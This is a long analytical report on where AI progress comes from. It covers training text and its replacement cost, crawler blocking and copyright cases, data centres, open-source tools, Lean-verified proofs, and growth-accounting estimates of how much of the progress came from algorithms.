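People often confuse the two percentage columns. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the text collected for GPT-3 but only 60% of the text used in training. Baack's statement that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl is correct only for the collected text. Neither figure measures how much each source contributed to GPT-3's abilities.

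OpenAI also contributed AI-specific work by filtering the outside web text. It started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, just over 1%, by selecting pages that resembled high-quality reference texts and removing near-duplicates.

The two book collections are harder to trace. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that neither had been released publicly, so outsiders can't check which books they contain or how OpenAI got them. Books3, a similar collection in The Pile, is known to have come from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site.

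Other developers added whatever text they could find in large amounts. *RegMix* (2024) tested different proportions of court opinions, medical papers, European Parliament proceedings, emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, and answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, among other sources. It also included public code from GitHub, where programmers store and share their work.

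Code became more important over time. Google DeepMind took 3% of Gopher's training examples from GitHub because it wanted the model to learn mainly from ordinary text, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that code made up 62.6% of the data for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. That estimate comes indirectly from the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer's rules reflect which combinations of characters were common in the text used to build it, but OpenAI may have trained the model itself on a different mix.

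### What the text would cost to write

Kandpal and Raffel made the main attempt to put a price on all this writing. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated what it would cost to pay people to write as much text as each was trained on. Economists call this the replacement cost.

They combined the speed of 30 words a minute with a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words would take 33 minutes and cost $2.14, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150, and the 180 billion words that GPT-3 was trained on would cost about $385 million. The text for many recent models would cost more than $10 billion.

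For training costs, they used earlier estimates that cover hardware, energy and, for a few models, staff salaries. The text cost more than the training for every model they studied, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train.

Both assumptions are deliberately low. At $2.14 per thousand words, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write. Its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition, excluding printing, which is about 370 times as much. At *Britannica*'s cost per word, GPT-3's text would come to $144 billion instead of $385 million. Most web pages were written with far less care than an encyclopedia, so the true cost probably lies well inside that range, but the range is too wide to support a precise figure. It is much safer to conclude that the text would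 have cost more to write than the model cost to train.

Replacement cost differs from market price because it leaves out how easily a developer could use something else. A developer choosing between a million similar blogs would not pay any one blogger the full cost of writing. Many bloggers would accept less because they have already written their posts and lose nothing by selling a copy, but others would refuse to sell at any price.

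The replacement cost also doesn't measure a share of progress. If every page on the web had a second version in slightly different words, the replacement cost would double, but a model would learn hardly anything more. The ratio of replacement cost to training cost also rises whenever training gets cheaper. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is 20 times GPT-4's, but that doesn't mean its text contributed 20 times as much.

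A more direct method would be to remove some text, retrain the model and measure how much worse it gets. Kandpal and Raffel note that doing this exactly requires a new training run for every piece of text, so researchers use approximations, many of which still require too much computation for large models. Researchers use other methods, covered later, to measure how much data in general has contributed to progress.

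Replacement cost is still useful for classifying an input because it roughly shows who bore the cost. Writers spent at least hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of time on the text used to train GPT-3, while OpenAI paid only to collect and filter it. The text was almost entirely an outside input in 2020 if classified by who bore the cost.

### Blocking the crawlers

Since the 1990s, website owners have been able to ask crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically, to stay out of parts of a site by listing those parts in a small file called robots.txt. The system suited search engines, which had good reason to respect it. But it has no legal force of its own, and it doesn't let owners set terms for how anyone uses the copies.

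The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who study where AI data comes from, measured how websites' rules on the use of their data had changed. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) covered about 14,000 sites that supplied the widely used training collections C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The researchers used the Internet Archive's old copies of each site to reconstruct its rules month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

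In mid-2023, robots.txt files barred at least one AI organisation's crawler from about 1% of the tokens in the three collections, and by April 2024 from 5–7%. Among the largest sites, the share rose in a year from less than 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among large news sites from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise followed the introduction of GPTBot and Google-Extended, names that let site owners block OpenAI's and Google's AI crawlers without disappearing from Google's search results.

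These figures count a site as closed if it fully blocks any one of the organisations, so they overstate what most developers lost. Among the largest sites in C4, owners blocked OpenAI for 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic and Common Crawl for 13.3% each, and Meta for 4.1%. Sites' terms of service were stricter, restricting crawling or AI use for 45% of the tokens in C4, though most crawlers don't read such terms.

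Blocking also doesn't affect copies people have already made. The pages in C4 date from April 2019, and anyone can still download them. A developer that respects every block mainly loses new material, especially news. Longpre and colleagues expected the share of closed tokens in the full collections to rise by another 2 to 4 percentage points by April 2025. Despite the blocks, Common Crawl was still central to most AI training in late 2025, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025).

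Publishers have also complained about Common Crawl. In November 2025, an investigation by Alex Reisner for *The Atlantic* found millions of paywalled articles in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Many were from *The New York Times*, which had asked in July 2023 for its articles to be removed. In his reply, *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), calls several of the article's claims false and misleading, including the claim that his organisation had lied to publishers. The organisation says in a statement included in PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* that it has carried out every removal request as far as its technology allows. A spokesman for the *Times* said the paper understood that most of its content had been removed.

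### Licences and lawsuits

Some owners of text decided to sell. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements between AI companies and publishers such as *The Atlantic*, Vox Media and Wiley, as well as Reddit and the picture agency Shutterstock. Companies often keep the price private, so these deals show that a market exists but reveal little about what text is worth. The money goes to whoever controls a collection, who may not be the person who wrote it, and most people whose writing goes into training still receive nothing.

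Licensing an input does not necessarily make it AI-specific. When OpenAI licenses a newspaper article, it pays the publisher for work that reporters wrote for readers and that subscribers and advertisers mostly funded. An article would be AI-specific if the publisher commissioned it mainly to sell to AI companies.

In the United States, whether developers can legally train AI on copyrighted work depends largely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Two federal judges in California considered the rule in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. In Kadrey v. Meta, another judge ruled for Meta on the evidence before him. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*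 stresses that each decision depended on the facts of its case. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had similarly reported that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, and the judge rejected arguments that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

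The payment is 20 times Kandpal and Raffel's figure of $150 for a novel, but it isn't the market price of training on a book either, because Anthropic was settling a claim about how it had obtained the books. The judge had already accepted the training itself.

By contrast, the first US appeals court to rule on AI training rejected the developer's fair use defence. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used thousands of summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing legal search engine. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against it on 29 September 2026, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

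Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches, because Ross's product found existing court opinions rather than writing anything new. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested early in cases that are, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, takes the view stated in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Dozens of lawsuits had raised the general question, but US courts had still not settled it by 5 November 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

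### Was public text free to use?

People who think the use was fair usually compare it to how humans learn. Kandpal and Raffel, who favour paying writers, illustrate this case with a software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, makes the company's product faster and gets a raise. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger money. On this view, a model also learns general patterns and uses them to produce something new. Common Crawl's director put it more bluntly in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (Reisner, 2025): "You shouldn't have put your content on the internet" if you didn't want it there. A more practical argument is that if developers had to pay for every page, only the richest companies could afford to train large models.

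Opponents reply that publishing something for readers is different from agreeing to its use in a commercial product. Most writers put their work online before they had heard of language models, and nobody asked their permission. Robots.txt allows crawling unless the site owner blocks it, and until 2023 owners had little reason to think about AI crawlers. The comparison with the engineer also fails because a model trained on the work of thousands of writers might take many of their customers, which one reader couldn't do.

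Much of the disagreement is about that last point. The comparison with a human reader is fairly convincing if models mostly create new uses for text, but writers have a much stronger claim if models mostly replace the articles and books they learned from. This dispute doesn't affect the accounting here, since text can be an outside input whether its writers gave it, sold it or had it taken from them.

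Some researchers avoid the dispute by using text that anyone may reuse. Kandpal and Raffel mention three such collections, each with hundreds of billions to trillions of words, about as many as GPT-3 was trained on or more. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes another, which draws first on permissively licensed sources and includes examples of instructions and reasoning. These collections cover a different mix of subjects from the ordinary web, so the same number of words may not produce an equally capable model.

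### Data made to order

Developers also make or buy three main kinds of data. Synthetic text is text that one model writes to train another, such as textbook chapters or worked solutions to maths problems. Expert-written tasks are questions that developers pay specialists such as chemists or lawyers to write, often with a marking guide. A training environment is software in which a model practises tasks. In a typical one, the model tries to fix a bug in a program, automatic tests check the result, and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that led to a pass.

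Web text is a poor source for this kind of practice. A web page usually shows a finished answer without the failed attempts. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the text in web collections doesn't match the tasks people give to chatbots.

Data made for training matters most in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from this stage, although more computing power in the initial stage still helps. They also list a data shortage among the things that could slow progress before 2030. A shortage would give developers another reason to make their own data.

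Outsiders can't tell exactly how much current models rely on data made for training, because most developers disclose at most the size of their training data. Text that people wrote for other people probably still makes up most of the data used in the initial stage of training, since no other source is as large or as varied. Data made for training probably accounts for most of what developers spend on data and a growing share of the gains.

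Expert-written tasks and training environments are AI-specific because developers commission them for AI and would have no other use for them. Records of people's conversations with chatbots are also AI-specific because they would not exist without AI, even though the users only wanted answers.

Synthetic text is AI-specific too, although the model that wrote it learned from the web. An analyst can count the web text once, as an outside input to that model, and treat the work of generating and checking the new text as AI-specific. Counting the web text again each time a model rewrites it would inflate the outside share. The web is becoming harder to classify because AI wrote an unknown part of what people now post there.

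## Tracing cloud data centres and open-source software

Search engines had to copy and index the web long before anyone trained a language model on it, and no single computer could do that. Google, Amazon and other internet companies filled warehouses with computers and wrote software to make thousands of them work on one job. AI developers later reused much of that software and some of the buildings, though the largest training runs needed new networks, cooling and power supplies. They also used a large amount of free software that others had written for science, business and general programming.

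### Computers the size of warehouses

In *The Datacenter as a Computer*, Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan (2018) call the data centres that Google and its rivals built "warehouse-scale computers". An ordinary data centre houses many small programs, often for different companies, each on its own machines. In a warehouse-scale computer, a single company runs a few very large programs, each on hundreds or thousands of machines. In the first edition (2009), Barroso and Hölzle argued that engineers should design such a building as one computer.

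Web search shows why. Barroso and colleagues suppose the web has 100 billion pages, each 4 kilobytes after compression, for a total of 400 terabytes. The index, which lists the pages containing each word, is about as large. A search company therefore splits the index among a few thousand machines. When someone searches for "new york restaurants", each machine checks its part of the index and returns its best matches, which another machine merges. The machines exchange very little data, since a query is only about a hundred bytes long.

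The companies saved money by using low-end servers and the kind of disk found in desktop computers. More than 4% of the disks could fail in a year, and reported restarts ranged from 1.2 to 16 per server per year. At those rates, a program running on 1,000 servers would be affected by a restart every half hour to seven hours. Perfect hardware would have cost far too much, so engineers wrote software that kept working when machines failed.

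MapReduce, which Google described publicly in 2004, made such software much easier to write. The programmer writes two short procedures. The "map" procedure runs on each piece of the data separately, and the "reduce" procedure combines the results. Barroso and colleagues give the example of finding similar academic papers by counting how often other papers cite them together. The map step turns each reference list into pairs, so a paper that cites A, B and C produces AB, AC and BC. The reduce step counts how often each pair appears. MapReduce itself divides the data, moves it between machines and repeats any work lost in a crash.

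Programmers outside Google wrote similar free systems, first Hadoop and later Spark, which is faster because it keeps more of the data in memory. OpenAI used Spark to find near-duplicate pages when it filtered the web text for GPT-3. Google also used a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. Its engineers used Borg's ideas in Kubernetes, a free program that does the same for anyone's machines.

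In 2006, Amazon began renting out computers for 10 cents an hour. These were virtual machines, programs that behave like separate computers and let several customers share one physical server. At that price, a student could run 100 machines for ten hours for $100. Barroso and colleagues write that rental made warehouse-scale computers available to "anyone with a credit card".

### What a training run could reuse

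Google's billion-weight network, trained on YouTube stills, ran on ordinary machines of this kind. Each copy of the network sent its changes as soon as they were ready, so a slow machine did not hold up the others.

Developers later came to prefer synchronous training, in which all the machines finish a step, combine their corrections and start the next step together. Barroso and colleagues report that this gives better models, but each step takes as long as the slowest machine needs. Synchronous training also demands much more of the network than search does.

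In a typical design from the book, a switch with 48 ports connects 40 servers in a rack and uses its other eight ports to reach the rest of the building. If each port carries 40 gigabits a second, a server can send that much to a neighbour in its rack. But when all 40 servers send data to other racks at once, each gets only 8 gigabits a second. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so copying them at that speed would take nearly six minutes. Training software avoids sending the whole set at once by dividing the weights among machines, but the machines still exchange large amounts of data at each of a run's many thousands of steps.

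Web companies accepted slow links between racks because faster switches were expensive. As a rule of thumb, a switch with ten times the capacity costs about 100 times as much. The expense became worthwhile for large training runs, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on GPUs in a high-bandwidth cluster that Microsoft provided. Some of these faster networks, such as InfiniBand, also came from outside AI.

Power and cooling needed similar changes. If an ordinary server draws 300 watts, a rack of 40 draws 12 kilowatts, which fans and chilled air can handle. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, packs 72 GPUs into one rack, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A hall with enough electricity for 100 ordinary racks could power only ten of these, and its owner would have to install cooling pipes first. The land, outer building and grid connection are easier to reuse.

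AI developers reused storage and scheduling software with fewer changes. A crash on one machine usually stops a synchronous training run, so developers save copies of the weights at intervals and restart from the latest one. They could store these copies on systems that web companies had designed to survive disk failures. By early 2021 OpenAI was using Kubernetes to schedule work on clusters of up to 7,500 machines for models such as GPT-3. Most people used Kubernetes for websites, and OpenAI's engineers had to adapt it.

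In 2018 these data centres were still mainly an input from outside AI. Google already had its own AI chips, but Barroso and colleagues treat machine learning as one job among several, alongside search, video and the indexing of academic papers. The 50 busiest programs in Google's data centres used only about 60% of the processor time, so designers had to support many kinds of work. By contrast, a hall designed around liquid-cooled GPU racks in 2026 is AI-specific, even if it stands beside an older hall that serves email.

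### Advertising money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Chang (2026) writes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that the spending is meant to build AI infrastructure.

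These totals also cover other things, such as Amazon's delivery warehouses, so AI's share has to be estimated. Fitzgerald notes that the third quarter's spending equalled 84% of the spending in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. If the four companies spend no more on everything except AI in 2026 than they spent in total in 2024, then at least $470 billion of the $720 billion, or 65%, is for AI. The true share is probably well above that, because a good part of the 2024 spending was also for AI.

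Much of the money spent on AI comes from older businesses. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that growth in those businesses has slowed while AI spending has risen. Amazon's advertising revenue grew by 11% in the third quarter, the slowest rate since the company began publishing the figure in 2022. Sales in its own online shops grew by 2%, though an annual sale had moved to an earlier quarter. The companies have increasingly borrowed and issued shares to cover the gap. Cloud computing is growing much faster, and revenue from Microsoft's Azure rose 48% to $33.2 billion.

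As with the cloud companies' chips, the source of the money doesn't matter, so not all of this counts as a spillover from advertising to AI. If Google puts AI servers in a hall it built for search, the hall is an outside input, but if it spends its search profits on a new hall for AI, that is funding, because the company directs the work and expects a return. Counting the new hall as an outside input would make almost any AI spending "outside", because investors' money always has an earlier source.

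Funding can still affect how fast AI advances. A company with large, steady profits can spend billions on a project before anyone knows whether it will be profitable, whereas a start-up would first have to persuade lenders or investors. Advertising profits are therefore relevant to the counterfactual delay, even though they add nothing to the outside share.

### From Bitcoin to AI

Cryptocurrency miners built another set of sites that AI companies now want. Bitcoin miners use computers to compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. This uses so much electricity that miners looked for places with cheap power and got large connections to the grid.

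In late 2023 Ben Gagnon, the chief mining officer of Bitfarms, a company in Quebec, concluded that its power supplies were worth more than its mining machines. Tully (2026), in *Meet 'Captain Keel,' the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*, describes how Gagnon has since been turning the company into Keel Infrastructure, a developer of AI data centres. Tully calls the mining machines GPUs, but Bitcoin miners have for years used chips that can do only the Bitcoin calculation and so can't train a neural network. The reusable parts are the land, the electrical equipment and above all the right to draw power, which a new site may wait years to get. The chips, cooling and networking equipment have to be new. Many mining sheds also lack backup power, because a miner loses only an hour's income in an hour-long outage.

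The power connection counts as an outside input because miners arranged and paid for it before AI companies wanted it, but the refit is specific to AI. How good a deal the AI company gets depends on the price, and owners now know what their sites are worth. In June 2026 the data-centre developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in another miner, Genesis Digital Assets, and planned to convert its sites, according to Amir (2026), in *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*. An AI company that pays full value for a site still saves time, but the miner's shareholders collect most of the gain.

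### General tools and AI tools

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse, usually for free. The programs below are all open source, and a typical AI laboratory has used most of them.

| Software | Released | Where it began | Class at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, an operating system | 1991 | A student's hobby in Helsinki | Outside |
| Python, a programming language | 1991 | A Dutch research institute | Outside |
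| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | 2003 | The University of Illinois | Outside |
| NumPy, a library for tables of numbers | 2006 | Scientists who used Python | Outside |
| Torch | 2002 | A Swiss research institute | AI-specific |
| Theano | 2007 | The University of Montreal | AI-specific |
| TensorFlow | 2015 | Google | AI-specific |
| PyTorch | 2017 | Facebook | AI-specific |

Training a neural network requires working out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand for every new design and then wrote code for them. With Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch, they write only the calculation that turns an input into an output, and the library derives the rest and runs it on a GPU. A researcher can then try a new design in an afternoon. Hardly anyone outside machine learning needed this for networks with millions of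 weights, so it is reasonable to class these libraries as AI-specific, even though engineers and physicists sometimes use them.

The AI libraries depend on general tools at every level. Someone who trains a network in PyTorch typically writes Python, handles tables of numbers much as in NumPy, and runs everything on Linux. Compilers produce the programs that the computer runs. An analyst who classed the whole stack as AI-specific because PyTorch sits on top would underestimate the share of progress that came from outside AI.

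Some of this work, including NumPy, had little funding. NumPy lets Python programmers add, multiply and rearrange tables of numbers with a single command, while fast compiled code does the arithmetic. Travis Oliphant, an engineering professor at Brigham Young University, wrote it in 2005 and 2006 by combining two earlier libraries. One came from the institute that runs the Hubble Space Telescope, where astronomers needed to process images. Oliphant sold a manual to support the work, and for about a decade the project depended on volunteers and on employers who let staff contribute. It received its first grant in 2017, about $645,000 over two years from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation later gave another.

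By then machine-learning researchers were among NumPy's heaviest users, and the grants were meant to help data science in general. The early library clearly came from outside AI. Later improvements were partly specific to AI, but how they are classified makes little difference, because the grants were small and the core of the library already existed.

### Two prices for the same code

The best-known attempt to value open-source software is *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. It values the software in two ways, as The Decoder explains. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, while the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses a package had to write its own.

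Free software has no price, so Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou valued it by the cost of labour, much as Kandpal and Raffel did for web text. They counted the lines of code in each package, used a standard formula to estimate the programmers' time, and multiplied that by a wage. To measure how much the software is used, they combined two sources of data. The Census II survey records the open-source code inside software that companies sell, and the company BuiltWith records the code that websites use.

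If a package would cost $50,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it, it adds $50,000 to the first figure and $100 million to the second. Dividing the second figure ($8.8 trillion) by the first ($4.15 billion) therefore gives a rough average of 2,100 companies per package, with expensive packages counting for more.

The estimate also depends on whose wages the calculation uses. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the larger figure, and the low end assumes programmers in a low-wage country. According to the abstract that Willison (2024) quotes, 5% of the developers account for 96% of the larger figure.

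Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*, calls the study "fundamentally flawed", though helpful in parts, and notes that the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, sponsored it. The larger figure assumes that 2,000 companies would each write the same package, when in practice a few would write it and sell it to the rest, as software companies did before open source became common. Companies would also do without packages that they now use only because they are free. The $8.8 trillion is best read as a measure of how widely companies use the code.

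The smaller figure, $4.15 billion, is more useful for AI, though it covers packages unrelated to AI and largely omits operating systems such as Linux. At their 2026 rate of investment, the four big cloud companies spend that much about every two days. They could afford to replace the general tools that AI depends on, given enough programmers and time, but the Toronto laboratory that trained AlexNet in 2012 could not have. Free software was therefore most valuable to AI when the field had little money, which a dollar valuation doesn't reflect.

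### Lean, a live case

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step of a proof. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, and in 2017 its users began Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and checked theorems. Engineers also use Lean. In 2024 Amazon released a Lean verification of Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Mathematicians mostly come to Lean for Mathlib, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives as the main reason for choosing the language.

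Lean suits both mathematicians and AI because a small program called the kernel checks each finished proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean and Mathlib to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaProof learned by attempting proofs and using Lean to check each one, so Lean served as a training environment even though it wasn't built for that purpose.

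In 2026 AI developers used Lean to check new solutions to famous mathematical problems. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, fully in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, followed in November. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof working with the company's model Claude and released it only as Lean code, which is 17 million lines long. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), too many for human referees to check in any reasonable time.

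Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that leaves out "positive" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mistakes in real cases are less obvious. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

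Mathematicians had formally stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before Alpöge released the code. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the definitions they contributed to Mathlib, including that statement. After the release, volunteers copied the statement into a short file of its own and used two separate tools to confirm that the code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one day after the code's release.

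In 2017 Lean was an outside input by all three questions. In 2026 it is a mixed input, built on an older library that mathematicians wrote for one another. Since its founding in 2023, the organisation that develops Lean has counted AI-assisted proof among its purposes, along with mathematics and the checking of software and hardware. Its supporters include the Sloan and Simons foundations and Alex Gerko, who gave $10 million in 2025, half of it for Mathlib. In February 2026 Harmonic, an AI company that builds mathematical systems, announced its first donation. In July Amazon made the largest donation the organisation had received, but the money came from a group that works on automated reasoning, so it is hard to say how much of it was for AI.

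A second AI proof suggests how much work that library saved. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Mathlib lacked most of the definitions needed to state the theorem, so Axiom's system took them from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of those definitions. According to Xena, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, known as the sporadic groups.

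## Reading the published measurements

Several research groups have estimated how much of AI's progress came from more compute, more data and better algorithms. Their estimates of the share due to algorithms range from 5% to well over half, depending on the period, the task and the method. None of the groups separated outside inputs from AI-specific ones, so anyone who wants that split has to estimate it themselves, starting from these figures.

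### From growth rates to shares

Growth accounting compares the logarithms of the growth factors. If the compute used in leading training runs grows fivefold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Compute accounts for log 5 / log 15, or 59%, of the growth, and algorithms for 41%.

Comparing the raw factors instead of their logarithms would make the shares depend on the length of the period. Over one year, factors of 5 and 3 give shares of 62.5% and 37.5%. Over two years at the same pace, the factors are 25 and 9, which give 74% and 26%. The logarithms give 59% and 41% in both cases.

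Logarithms also shrink disagreements. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, their share would rise only from 41% to 53%.

Researchers can estimate the compute used to train a model from its size and number of training examples, or from the hardware and training time. They can't observe algorithmic progress directly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as a shift in the curve of models' ability plotted against their training compute. A better method moves the whole curve to the left, so the same ability needs less compute. Researchers estimate the size of the shift by comparing models from different years.

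### Averaging over every order

Logarithms can split growth among factors when those factors multiply. Inputs don't simply multiply to produce test scores, partly because scores can't exceed 100%, and the benefit of one input often depends on how much of another is present. Researchers therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

In an invented example, a program labels 60% of photographs correctly. More compute alone would raise that to 70%, a better algorithm alone to 64%, and both together to 80%.

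| Order | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 10 points | 10 points |
| Algorithm first | 16 points | 4 points |
| Average | 13 points | 7 points |

The Shapley method assigns 13 of the 20 points, or 65%, to compute and the other 35% to the algorithm. With three inputs, it averages over all six possible orders.

Separately, the two changes would have added 10 and 4 points, which leaves 6 points that appear only when both are present. The Shapley method gives each input half of those 6 points. That is a fair convention, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing one input. Without the extra compute, the program would have reached 64%, a loss of 16 points, whereas the Shapley method credits compute with 13.

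### Image recognition and early language models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to more than a hundred programs that researchers had tested on ImageNet. Their formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. Each curve also rises with the calendar year. They treat the effect of the year as algorithmic progress, so any improvement over time that isn't recorded as more operations or more images counts as a better algorithm.

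Epoch AI rounds the result to 45% from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data. The split varies a lot with the pair of models:

| Older model | Newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Of the newer models, ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101 date from the mid-2010s, and the other two are later and much larger. Algorithms mattered most in the years just after AlexNet, when researchers were still training on the same 1.2 million photographs. Data mattered more once they moved to larger datasets.

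Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute about every nine months, or multiplying it by 2.5 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 3.55 to 25.4 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of tenfold down to 1.4-fold.

An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used a simpler method. They retrained 15 well-known networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu object that the answer depends on the target. In their model, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves every three weeks. An old method might need almost unlimited compute to reach a very high score, so a hard target makes nearly all the progress look algorithmic.

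For language models, the main historical study is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and eight colleagues. They compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, and the confidence interval corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 5.3.

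A Shapley analysis attributed 60–95% of the improvement to more compute and data, and 5–40% to new algorithms. The algorithms' share fell after about 2018, when spending on compute rose sharply. That share can shrink when another contributor grows faster, even if algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

Compute and algorithms improved at the same time, so the study's data can't cleanly separate their effects, and dozens of alternative formulas gave a wide range of answers. The study also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out everything developers do to the model afterwards.

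### Newer estimates

Benchmark scores also reflect the later stages of training. But it is hard to compare old and new models on a single benchmark, because nearly every new model gets full marks on an old test and nearly every old model gets zero on a new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to place every model and benchmark on a single scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its score should rise along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases.

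They then used a second formula:

ability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The paper estimates *k* by comparing models of different sizes within each of three Llama families from Meta, since models in a family share methods and data. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

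That sixfold figure is the most useful recent estimate, but it is uncertain. The first two Llama families imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while the third implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. The full uncertainty range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

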